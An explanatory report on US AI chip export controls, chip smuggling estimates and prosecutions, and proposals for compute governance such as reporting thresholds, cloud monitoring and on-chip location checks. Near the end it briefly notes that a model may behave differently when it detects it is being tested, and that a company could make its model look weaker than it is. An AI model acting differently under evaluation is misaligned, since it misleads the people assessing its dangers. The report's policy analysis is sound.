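Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, does about half as many 8-bit operations a second as the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. One cause is that Chinese factories can't buy the most advanced lithography machines. SMIC, which makes Huawei's chips, fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre with its best mass-production process, compared with 224 million for the TSMC process that Nvidia is adopting.

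High-bandwidth memory is a more immediate problem. Huawei's leading chip of 2025 contained processor silicon from TSMC and memory from South Korea, much of it from stockpiles. Epoch AI expects the stockpiles to run out this year. Huawei has designed one version of the Ascend 950 around slower memory, which is easier to get in China. If Huawei had to rely entirely on Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if it smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as China produced that year, its output would reach only 11% of Nvidia's.

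Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, has said there is "no need to worry", because Huawei can match its rivals by linking more of its chips together, according to TechCentral. Huawei does this well. It sells a system that connects 384 of its Ascend chips over fast links, while Nvidia's equivalent connects 72 chips. Buyers defeated the controls of the 1990s in much the same way. But matching rivals with weaker chips takes a lot of them, and Huawei doesn't have enough.

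### How far behind are Chinese AI models?

Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, according to Epoch AI, which combines many tests into one index. The gap has varied between four and 14 months.

CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, measured a similar lag in April. It gave DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated, nine tests in subjects such as mathematics, software and hacking. It used a method from school examinations that gives each model an ability score and each question a difficulty score. The chance of a correct answer depends on the difference between the two scores. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored about the same as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

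DeepSeek's own results put DeepSeek V4 level with American models that were only two months old. The choice of tests explains much of the disagreement. On GPQA-Diamond, a public set of science questions, V4 scored 90% and the best American model 96%. On a private programming test that CAISI built, V4 scored 44% and the American model 78%. Developers can tune a model to public questions, deliberately or not, so the private test is probably better evidence.

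Stanford's 2026 AI Index found a gap of just 2.7% between the best American and Chinese models, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026). That figure is a difference in scores, so it doesn't contradict a lag of several months. On an easy test, a model that is months behind can score almost as well as the leader.

Hacking ability is more relevant to the military concern behind the controls. In July, the British and American AI institutes tested Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. On a separate set of 41 software flaws, it never gained full control of the target program,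 while the best American models did so about 20 times. But Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one attempt out of ten, so a model that is well behind the best ones can still be dangerous.

None of these measurements shows how much of the lag comes from the chip controls. Epoch AI's comparison starts in 2023, after the controls began, so it does not show what the lag was before them. The tests also cover only models that companies have released.

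Chinese developers may also be keeping up through methods that chip controls don't restrict. In distillation, a developer trains a model on the answers of a better one, which takes far less computing than developing the same skills from scratch. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Faced with less compute and fewer tokens, Chinese AI labs are tightening* that US agencies have accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models, though analysts also credit more efficient methods. But by November, Ahmed (2026) was suggesting in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that export controls and a crackdown on distillation could increase the lag to nine months.

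Chinese developers say they are short of chips. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told an interviewer in 2024 that the company's problem had never been money but the embargo on advanced chips. In its December 2025 technical report on the V3.2 model, DeepSeek attributed the model's narrower general knowledge partly to having used less training computation than its rivals. Developers have some incentive to blame the controls for weak results, but their complaints are more believable because they contradict the government's preferred message of self-reliance.

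DeepSeek's early success is weak evidence that the controls failed. The hedge fund run by its founder, Liang Wenfeng, had 1,000 GPUs by 2019 and later spent roughly $180 million on two data centres, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. Only four other Chinese companies had that many chips at the time. Using Huawei's chips delayed the training of a later DeepSeek model, and the company still ran most of its service on Western chips, according to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*.

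### How do researchers count smuggled chips?

Epoch AI estimated the number of smuggled chips in two ways. The first starts with cases in which prosecutors or journalists say that chips left the legal supply chain. These cases added up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Epoch AI reduces this total because some of the allegations may be false and some of the chips may never have reached China, then raises it to allow for undetected smuggling.

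A simplified version shows how much depends on that last step. Suppose half of the alleged chips reached China and investigators have detected a quarter of all smuggling.

282,000 × 0.5 ÷ 0.25 = 564,000

The total is 1.4 million if they have detected only 10%, and 176,000 if they have detected 80%. Epoch AI considers detection rates anywhere in this range plausible, and its full model gives a middle estimate of 530,000 by this method.

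The second method is based on sales by dealers inside China, where reselling the chips is legal. It multiplies the number of dealers, between 38 and 150 in 2024, by the number of chips each sells in a year, which could be from about 200 to 12,000. After allowing for buyers who don't use dealers, this gives 700,000. Combining the two methods gives the earlier estimate of 660,000.

CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, estimated that around 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, within a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. ChinaTalk's total of 452,000 H100-equivalents also falls within Epoch AI's range. This agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because ChinaTalk built on the CNAS figure and Epoch AI used part of CNAS's method.

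Trade statistics provide a more independent check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smuggling would explain the difference, though countries' trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons.

### Prosecutions and inspectors

Most known schemes used companies outside China that bought servers as if for themselves and passed them on. In the largest prosecution, the US Justice Department accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware through such a company. Prosecutors explicitly allege in the indictment that $510 million of it reached China, but they appear to believe that at least half of the $2.5 billion did. No court has yet tested those claims. In a smaller case, involving the company Hao Global, a plea deal covered 1,776 H100s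 that are believed to have reached China.

Chinese universities on US blacklists have also obtained Nvidia chips, according to records described by Yang (2026).

BIS is small for the job. In 2025 it had one export control officer, an official who checks on goods abroad, for all of South-East Asia. Its annual budget was about $190 million, and the hardware in the Supermicro case alone was worth 13 times that. Congress has since given it more money, but an inspector who finds the right number of chips in a building still can't tell whether they will stay there.

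### The Megaspeed case

Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs between its founding in 2023 and November 2025. When Nvidia inspected its sites, it counted servers holding about 86,000. Epoch AI includes the missing 50,000 in its list of alleged diversions but says it is possible that none of them went to China. Some might have been in storage or on their way to a data centre, for example.

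The US Commerce Department opened an investigation into Megaspeed in 2024. In June 2025, Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list and American agents inspected it in Singapore, and the Justice Department then took over the criminal case, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). Bloomberg found that Megaspeed still imported another $787 million of Nvidia chips after the cut-off, as reported in Stanciuc's *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (2026).

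Megaspeed denies breaking export rules and points out that BIS, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia have inspected it. China Money Network's *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (2026) reports that Nvidia also called the allegations "thoroughly investigated and debunked", while China's embassy called them groundless smears. Singapore is investigating the company for possible fraud and for misleading suppliers. By November 11 nobody had reported charges against Megaspeed or Nvidia, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026).

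Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, with regret, that he believed computers containing Nvidia's chips were being smuggled, but maintained that the company had complied with the controls and was strengthening its safeguards (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). It was his first acknowledgement that Nvidia's advanced chips had been smuggled to China, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). He blamed a "very complicated" supply chain, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026).

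Senators also questioned Huang about his relationship with a former Megaspeed executive whom US intelligence officials reportedly suspect of links to Chinese intelligence. Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, argued that the main questions were how Nvidia had put profit ahead of national security and why the government had let it (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Huang's testimony establishes that some smuggling happens, but not how much or where Megaspeed's missing chips are.

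### What have the controls cost?

Nvidia sold China almost $18 billion of H20s before the United States restricted them in April 2025, and then took a charge of $4.5 billion, mostly for H20 stock it could no longer sell. Those figures roughly show the size of the market that American companies are losing. The net loss is smaller, because demand for AI chips has been so strong that Nvidia could use much of that factory capacity for other customers.

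The damage to other suppliers may have been worse. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that American companies lost about $130 billion in stock market value after the government restricted sales to their Chinese customers. The suppliers also became less profitable, employed fewer people, and often dropped Chinese customers that weren't restricted. The estimate covers export controls in general and measures the losses investors expected, which may differ from the companies' actual losses.

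China has retaliated with its own controls on minerals. In December 2024, a day after Washington restricted high-bandwidth memory, Beijing banned exports to the United States of gallium and germanium, two metals used in electronics. In 2025 it cut off rare earths and magnets. According to SemiAnalysis, US commerce secretary Howard Lutnick said that resuming Nvidia's sales to China was necessary to restart those shipments. Trading away chips the government had called dangerous is hard to reconcile with a policy based on national security.

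Companies in allied countries also lose business. ASML made over a third of its sales in China in 2024, and South Korean companies make most of the world's high-bandwidth memory. Allied governments have to weigh those losses against a security benefit that goes largely to the United States.

Critics worry most that the controls strengthen China's chip industry. Huawei reportedly made 200,000 Ascend 910B chips in 2024, when China was legally importing about a million Nvidia GPUs, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. This year's estimate is 1.5 million Ascends, more than seven times the 2024 figure. The controls gave Chinese companies a good reason to buy chips they had previously avoided, and their orders now pay for Huawei's research.

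However, Beijing wanted a domestic chip industry regardless of the controls. It set up a national chip investment fund in 2014, eight years before the AI controls. In 2025, when the United States was again allowing sales of the H20, Chinese regulators banned companies from buying it, apparently to promote Chinese alternatives, according to IFP, a Washington think tank.

### Where supporters and opponents disagree

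The case for the controls is that they limit how much computing power China can get. McGuire argues in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that they should remain because Huawei can't catch Nvidia. If that is right, selling American chips to China would give it computing power it couldn't otherwise get. The high price of smuggled chips, the developers' complaints and the shortage of memory all suggest that the controls restrict supply. Fewer chips also mean fewer people and companies using AI, even if the best Chinese model is nearly as good as the best American one. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, though lower prices in China must explain part of the gap.

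Opponents of the restrictions can point to ChinaTalk's table, in which smuggled and rented chips make up just over half of China's computing power. They can also argue that in securing its lead in chips, the United States has lost sales, suffered mineral shortages and strengthened Huawei, and has gained a lead of seven or eight months in AI models. China's armed forces probably need far fewer chips than its AI companies do, so they will be the last to run short.

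Much of the disagreement is about how much an eight-month delay matters. If AI develops steadily, China will soon have whatever America has today, and the delay provides little except time to prepare defences. If AI speeds up its own development, the same delay could mean a much larger gap in ability, and the country with more chips could pull further ahead. Past lags don't show which is more likely, because they come from a period when people did most of the research.

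The argument about Huawei is easier to test. Epoch AI's forecast depends on Chinese factories producing little high-bandwidth memory before 2028. If they produce much more, the controls will have delayed China by a few years but created a permanent competitor. If Huawei's output is still around 1% of Nvidia's by then, it will be hard to argue that selling China more American chips would have held Huawei back further.

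## Should governments supervise how large computers are used?

Export controls affect who can get AI chips, but the owner of a chip can use it for almost anything. As of December 2026, an American company can train any AI model it can afford without federal approval. Some researchers and lawmakers want governments to supervise how the largest computers are used, at home as well as abroad. They worry mainly about models that could help someone design a pathogen or attack computer networks, or that might pursue goals nobody intended.

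### Why regulate computing?

In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Sastry, Heim and colleagues make the best-known case for compute governance, which means using control over computing resources, or knowledge of them, to influence the development and use of AI. An AI developer needs data, algorithms, skilled people and computing power. Data and algorithms are information, so once someone has published them, anyone can copy them at almost no cost. In the 1970s, for example, the US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm and failed. Computing power comes from physical machines, which have four useful properties:

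- **Detectable:** Training a leading model takes thousands of chips in a building that uses a lot of electricity.
- **Excludable:** Whoever holds a chip can stop other people from using it.
- **Quantifiable:** Officials can count chips and look up their speeds.
- **Made by few suppliers:** A handful of companies design the chips, make them and build the machines that make them.

The paper also explains why regulating the use of finished models wouldn't be enough. Running a model takes far fewer chips than training it, so a regulator would struggle to find every copy, especially a stolen one. A single small use could also do great harm if someone used a model to design a pathogen and posted the design online. The paper's 19 contributors, several of them from OpenAI, disagreed about which policies were desirable.

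### Do the four properties still hold?

The biggest sites have become easier to detect since 2024, and nobody can hide one as large as Colossus 2. But much of the world's AI computing power is in places that Epoch AI doesn't track, and an observer who can see a building still can't tell what the chips inside are doing.

Exclusion has worked less well, since Chinese companies have got around the controls by smuggling and renting chips. Restricting chips also doesn't stop people from getting finished models, because Chinese developers publish the weights of models that are only months behind the best American ones.

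Hardware is easier to measure than what someone has done with it. The number of operations in a training run depends on how long and how efficiently the chips ran, which the developer knows best. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that the European, American and British approaches have relied on developers' own figures, and that none of those governments has an independent technical way to check them.

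The concentration of suppliers has lasted best. TSMC and ASML still dominate their parts of the industry, and Huawei remains far behind Nvidia. More companies, including Google and Amazon, now design AI chips, but that matters less while they mostly depend on the same factories. Ansari warns that this advantage is temporary. Governments that want controls built into chips will have to develop those controls before many more companies can make chips without them.

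### Laws that count training operations

Export rules mostly restrict chips according to their speed, using measures such as total processing performance (TPP). Newer AI laws instead use the total number of operations used to train a model.

| Law | Threshold (FLOP) | Status | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | In force | Notify the European Commission, assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents |
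| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | In force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours |

Under the EU law, a model above the threshold is presumed to pose a "systemic risk", though its developer can argue that it doesn't. In California and New York, only developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) gives the reporting deadlines for both states. None of the three laws requires a developer to get permission before training a model.

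To see how large these thresholds are, assume again that an H100-class GPU sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s.

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ GPU-seconds

2.5 × 10¹¹ ÷ 3,600 ≈ 69 million GPU-hours

Reaching the American threshold would take 100,000 GPUs about 29 days and cost roughly $210 million at $3 per GPU-hour. The EU's threshold is a tenth of that, about 7 million GPU-hours and $21 million. The university group in the earlier example, with its 7-billion-parameter model, would have to do about 2,400 times as much training to reach the American threshold, so these laws affect almost no academic research.

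At the same efficiency, Colossus 2 could finish a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about two days. A satellite could easily find the site, but nobody could use its images to distinguish that run from the site's other work.

### How would the main proposals work?

The simplest proposal is to make developers report large training runs. President Biden's 2023 order, which Trump later revoked, did this for runs above 10²⁶ FLOP. It also required reports on clusters with fast links that could exceed 10²⁰ operations a second, or about 100,000 H100s in 16-bit arithmetic. Ansari thinks the order showed that governments can run such a system, but nobody found out how well it would work against a developer who wanted to cheat.

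Under a licensing system, a developer would describe the planned training run, its security and its safety tests, then wait for approval before starting. The regulator could refuse, or require the developer to pause halfway for tests. This would give more protection than a reporting requirement, but the regulator would have to judge the dangers of a model that doesn't exist yet.

Under either system, somebody has to notice developers who don't report or apply. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving much of this work to the companies that provide computing power, similar to the way governments require airlines to check passengers' identities. Providers would protect models from theft, record how much computing each customer used, verify customers' claims and cut off customers who broke the rules.

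Suppose a customer rents 50,000 H100s for 60 days. That is 72 million GPU-hours, so the provider can tell from the bill alone that the customer may have passed 10²⁶ FLOP. The provider would first check how busy the chips had been and whether the work looked like training. If so, it would ask for the customer's licence or report, and tell the regulator if the customer had neither. Under the strictest version, it would also suspend the account.

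Software can already help to recognise AI training from signals such as power use and network traffic. Ansari cites classifiers that did so with 95% accuracy. But if 500 of a provider's 10,000 jobs were AI training, and a classifier mislabelled 5% of training jobs and 5% of other jobs, it would flag 475 training jobs and 475 others, so half the alarms would be false. Nobody has systematically tested these classifiers against customers who disguise their work.

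Providers would find other claims much harder to verify. Heim and colleagues say a provider would need access to a customer's code and data to confirm which data the customer used or whether it ran a particular safety test. They also want the rules to cover companies that use their own data centres. This is essential, because Google and Meta would otherwise be exempt, but these companies would be keeping records on themselves, so an outside auditor would have to check them.

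Governments could also reserve computing power for safety research or for the public benefit, which Sastry and colleagues discuss as a way to steer AI without banning anything. One per cent of Colossus 2 would give researchers about as much AI computing power as all of Frontier. At $3 per GPU-hour, that share would cost a government about $390 million a year, and a programme like INCITE could allocate it. This would help researchers find and fix dangers, but it wouldn't stop a careless company from creating them.

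### How could countries check each other?

Some researchers want a treaty, because developers could escape national rules by moving their work abroad. One of them, Haydn Belfield, has proposed a version of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty for advanced chips, with an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency to oversee AI.

Suppose two countries agree that neither will train a model with more than 10²⁷ FLOP. Each would declare its data centres, and inspectors would check the chips there against a registry that tracked every chip from the factory. Counting chips would show how much training a country could do, but not how much it had done. American officials had a similar problem when they inspected exported computers in the 1990s.

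Ansari describes a possible solution in which the chips would regularly save a copy of the model's parameters during training and send inspectors a short digital fingerprint of it, which reveals nothing about the parameters. Later, the inspectors would choose two saved copies and repeat the training between them on a computer that both countries trusted. If the result didn't match, the developer's account of the training would be false. Researchers haven't yet made this method secure and efficient enough for a treaty, and it wouldn't cover chips that a country hadn't declared.

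### Controls built into chips

Engineers could build some of these checks into the chips. The three main ideas are location checks, usage records and remote authorisation.

A location check relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light. A trusted server in Singapore sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres away, so an answer from there would take at least

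2 × 2,600 ÷ 300,000 ≈ 0.017 seconds, or 17 milliseconds.

If the answer arrives in 5 milliseconds, the chip is at most 750 kilometres from the server and can't be in Shenzhen. A late answer is much weaker evidence, because a poor connection would also cause a delay. A smuggler could also keep the chip off the internet, so officials would have to investigate chips that stopped answering. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years, and the H100 already has secure hardware that could sign the answers.

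Usage records would come from a counter on the chip that adds up its operations. The H100 has such counters, but Nvidia designed them for finding faults, and an owner could probably tamper with them. One proposal would add 10,000 small security circuits, but nobody has built a working prototype. At 40,000 transistors each, the circuits would take up 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion transistors.

With remote authorisation, a chip would need a digital licence that expired unless somebody renewed it. In one design, a chip with an expired licence would run at 1% of its normal speed. The basic idea isn't new, since Intel has sold processors with features that customers pay to unlock. But it is much harder to protect a licence from an owner who has the chip in a laboratory.

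Ansari rates 20 mechanisms by how close they are to use. These are some of them:

| Readiness | Examples |
|---|---|
| In use, or working prototypes exist | Cloud billing records, electricity monitoring, inspections, suspending cloud accounts |
| Needs engineering but no basic research | Location checks by software, a chip registry, identity checks on cloud customers |
| Needs research | Tamper-resistant usage counters, proof of how a developer trained a model, remote off-switches |
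| Speculative | Training that starts only if several parties approve, chips with built-in limits on the size of a cluster |

The tools a treaty would need most are among the least ready. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip controls, and that the new chips would take another four years to become common. If the companies started now, the chips would become common sometime between 2032 and 2034.

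These controls wouldn't have to be unbreakable. A government with an advanced laboratory could alter individual chips, but it couldn't practically alter thousands of them. Ansari argues that cheating should cost companies more than obeying the rules, and that cheating by a government should leave traces that inspectors can find. A hidden flaw added during design or manufacture would be a worse danger, because it would affect every chip in the production run.

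### The Chip Security Act

The US Congress is considering the first of these ideas. Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on March 26, 2026, a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of Supermicro with diverting Nvidia chips to China. Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act* gives the vote as 42–0, while Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports a voice vote.

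Under the committee's version, the Commerce Department would have a year to require a security mechanism for exported AI chips that shows whether someone has illegally diverted them. The department could choose location signals or settle for periodic inspections of the buyer's site. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that an owner who knows when inspectors are coming can move things beforehand. The criticism is sensible, and short-notice visits would be an easy improvement.

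The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who supports the bill, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives didn't put this in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to questions about it. Nvidia already has a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres, and the tool could show which country the chips are in.

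The cost to the government is unlikely to be a serious obstacle. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates federal spending of $12 million through 2031. Tracking might even help exporters. The bill's 2025 text, in ETO AGORA's *Chip Security Act 2025* (2025), suggests that better detection of smuggling could allow larger and faster shipments to friendly countries.

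Supporters have tried to add the measure to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. Tim Scott, the Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed a group of chip bills for the first time on December 3 (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). Five days later, House Republicans released a defence bill with new requirements for companies to track their chips (Shepardson and Freifeld, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, 2026). The House had not yet voted on it. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said the bill would also require the Commerce Department to license remote access to AI chips.

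The Chip Security Act covers the location of chips but not how they are used. Foster plans to go further with a bill next year that would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU. The system would check the licence before the chip could connect.

### What if dangerous models need less computing?

Thresholds based on the number of operations will miss dangerous models if developers learn to train them with less computing. Suppose the computing needed for a given ability halves every year. A model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train in 2026 would take about 6 × 10²⁴ in 2030, which is below even the EU's threshold. Lowering the thresholds to keep up would bring more and more universities and small companies under the rules.

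Supporters reply that the thresholds are meant to catch the most capable new models, whatever those can do. They argue that by the time a small company can match today's leading models, governments and security teams will have had several years to study them and prepare. This is a good argument for early warning, but early warning doesn't help if no defence exists against what a model can do.

Developers can also deliberately avoid a threshold. A company could train a large model, keep it private, and use its answers to train a smaller one below the threshold. Rules that cover models used only inside a company would apply to the large model, if the company reported it. Fine-tuning is harder to track because it is very common and typically takes less than 1% of the original training computation.

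Developers can also avoid attention by spreading training over many sites. Start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections, and in one case the sites exchanged results only every 38 minutes. These runs have been small so far. Training a 10-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²² FLOP, less than a thousandth of California's threshold. A much larger run would still need tens of thousands of chips, so a registry or shared records from cloud companies might reveal it. But if these methods keep improving, searching for giant data centres will become less useful.

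Heavy computation after training is a more serious problem. A model can do better at a task by reasoning for longer, trying many answers or working with other copies of itself. Ansari (2026) gives the example in *Beyond Training* of a system that matches the abilities of a 10²⁶-FLOP model with only 10²⁴ FLOP of training because it uses more computation on each question. The laws' training thresholds don't count that extra computation. California does count later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for good results, but not the computing that customers use afterwards.

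A second threshold for use would be hard to set. A model with 200 billion parameters needs about 4 × 10¹¹ FLOP to write one token. If 10,000 copies each wrote 50 tokens a second for a month, they would use about 5 × 10²³ FLOP, or half a per cent of the American training threshold. A large hacking operation or a busy customer service department could use that much. Cloud companies already have tools to monitor and block users, but Ansari found none that would be adequate against a capable government running the model on its own computers.

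Ansari sees training thresholds as a first screen for models that need closer testing. That seems right, because a threshold is a good way to identify the few companies that spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model, but a poor measure of how dangerous the model is.

### Could a limit measure prediction instead?

On November 30, 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their models may exceed human ability. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that they suggested perplexity as the measure, an idea from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

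Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so a lower score is better. Suppose a model gives the first word of a two-word text a probability of 1/2 and the second 1/8. The product is 1/16, and its square root is 1/4, the model's average probability per word. Perplexity is 1 divided by that average, or 4, which means the model was as uncertain as someone choosing among four equally likely words.

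A limit on perplexity deals with the objection about efficiency. If the limit is a perplexity of 4, it applies equally to two companies even when one reaches it with a tenth of the computing that the other needs. Counting operations has a different advantage, because a regulator can estimate the size of a run before it starts and check the estimate against the number of chips. Measuring perplexity requires access to the model and a set of text that it hasn't seen before.

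Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. For example, a company could make its model look weaker than it is by training it without the kind of text used in the test. Kaplan also warned that the limit would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which can make a model much better at programming without making it better at predicting ordinary text.

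Kaplan's objection is strong because it means the limit could change how companies build powerful models without slowing them down. Direct tests of dangerous abilities, such as breaking into a network, seem closer to what governments want to know. But they are harder to design, and a model may behave differently if it can detect that it is being tested.

### Who would control the switch?

Any system for supervising computers gives someone information about other people's work. Sastry and colleagues recommend excluding small-scale computing. A threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP does this, because a training run that large costs $210 million, which no private individual is likely to spend. Monitoring how people use finished models would be far more intrusive, because the records could include millions of people's questions about their health or politics.

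The law also limits what a government can do. Biden's reporting rules ended when the next president revoked the order behind them, so a lasting American licensing system would probably need an act of Congress. Cloud companies with European customers must follow EU privacy law when they send personal data to the United States. No national regulator can easily inspect a data centre in another country, so Heim and colleagues consider international agreement essential.

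Remote authorisation raises the hardest political problem. If the United States could switch off Nvidia chips around the world, it could stop a terrorist group from using stolen ones. It could also threaten to close an ally's data centres in a trade dispute, and countries that already worry about depending on American cloud companies would have a much better reason to buy from Huawei. A hacker who took over the system might shut down hospitals and banks in several countries at once. An oppressive government could use the system against its critics at home, and large AI companies might lobby for licence rules that their smaller competitors couldn't meet.

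A group of governments could share control, so that a chip stops working only if most of them agree. That would make abuse harder, but it would also slow the response in an emergency, and nobody has worked out such a system in detail. Reports and inspections are harder to abuse because they give a government information but no power to shut chips off. But a government that relied on them might discover a dangerous training run in another country and have no quick way to stop it.
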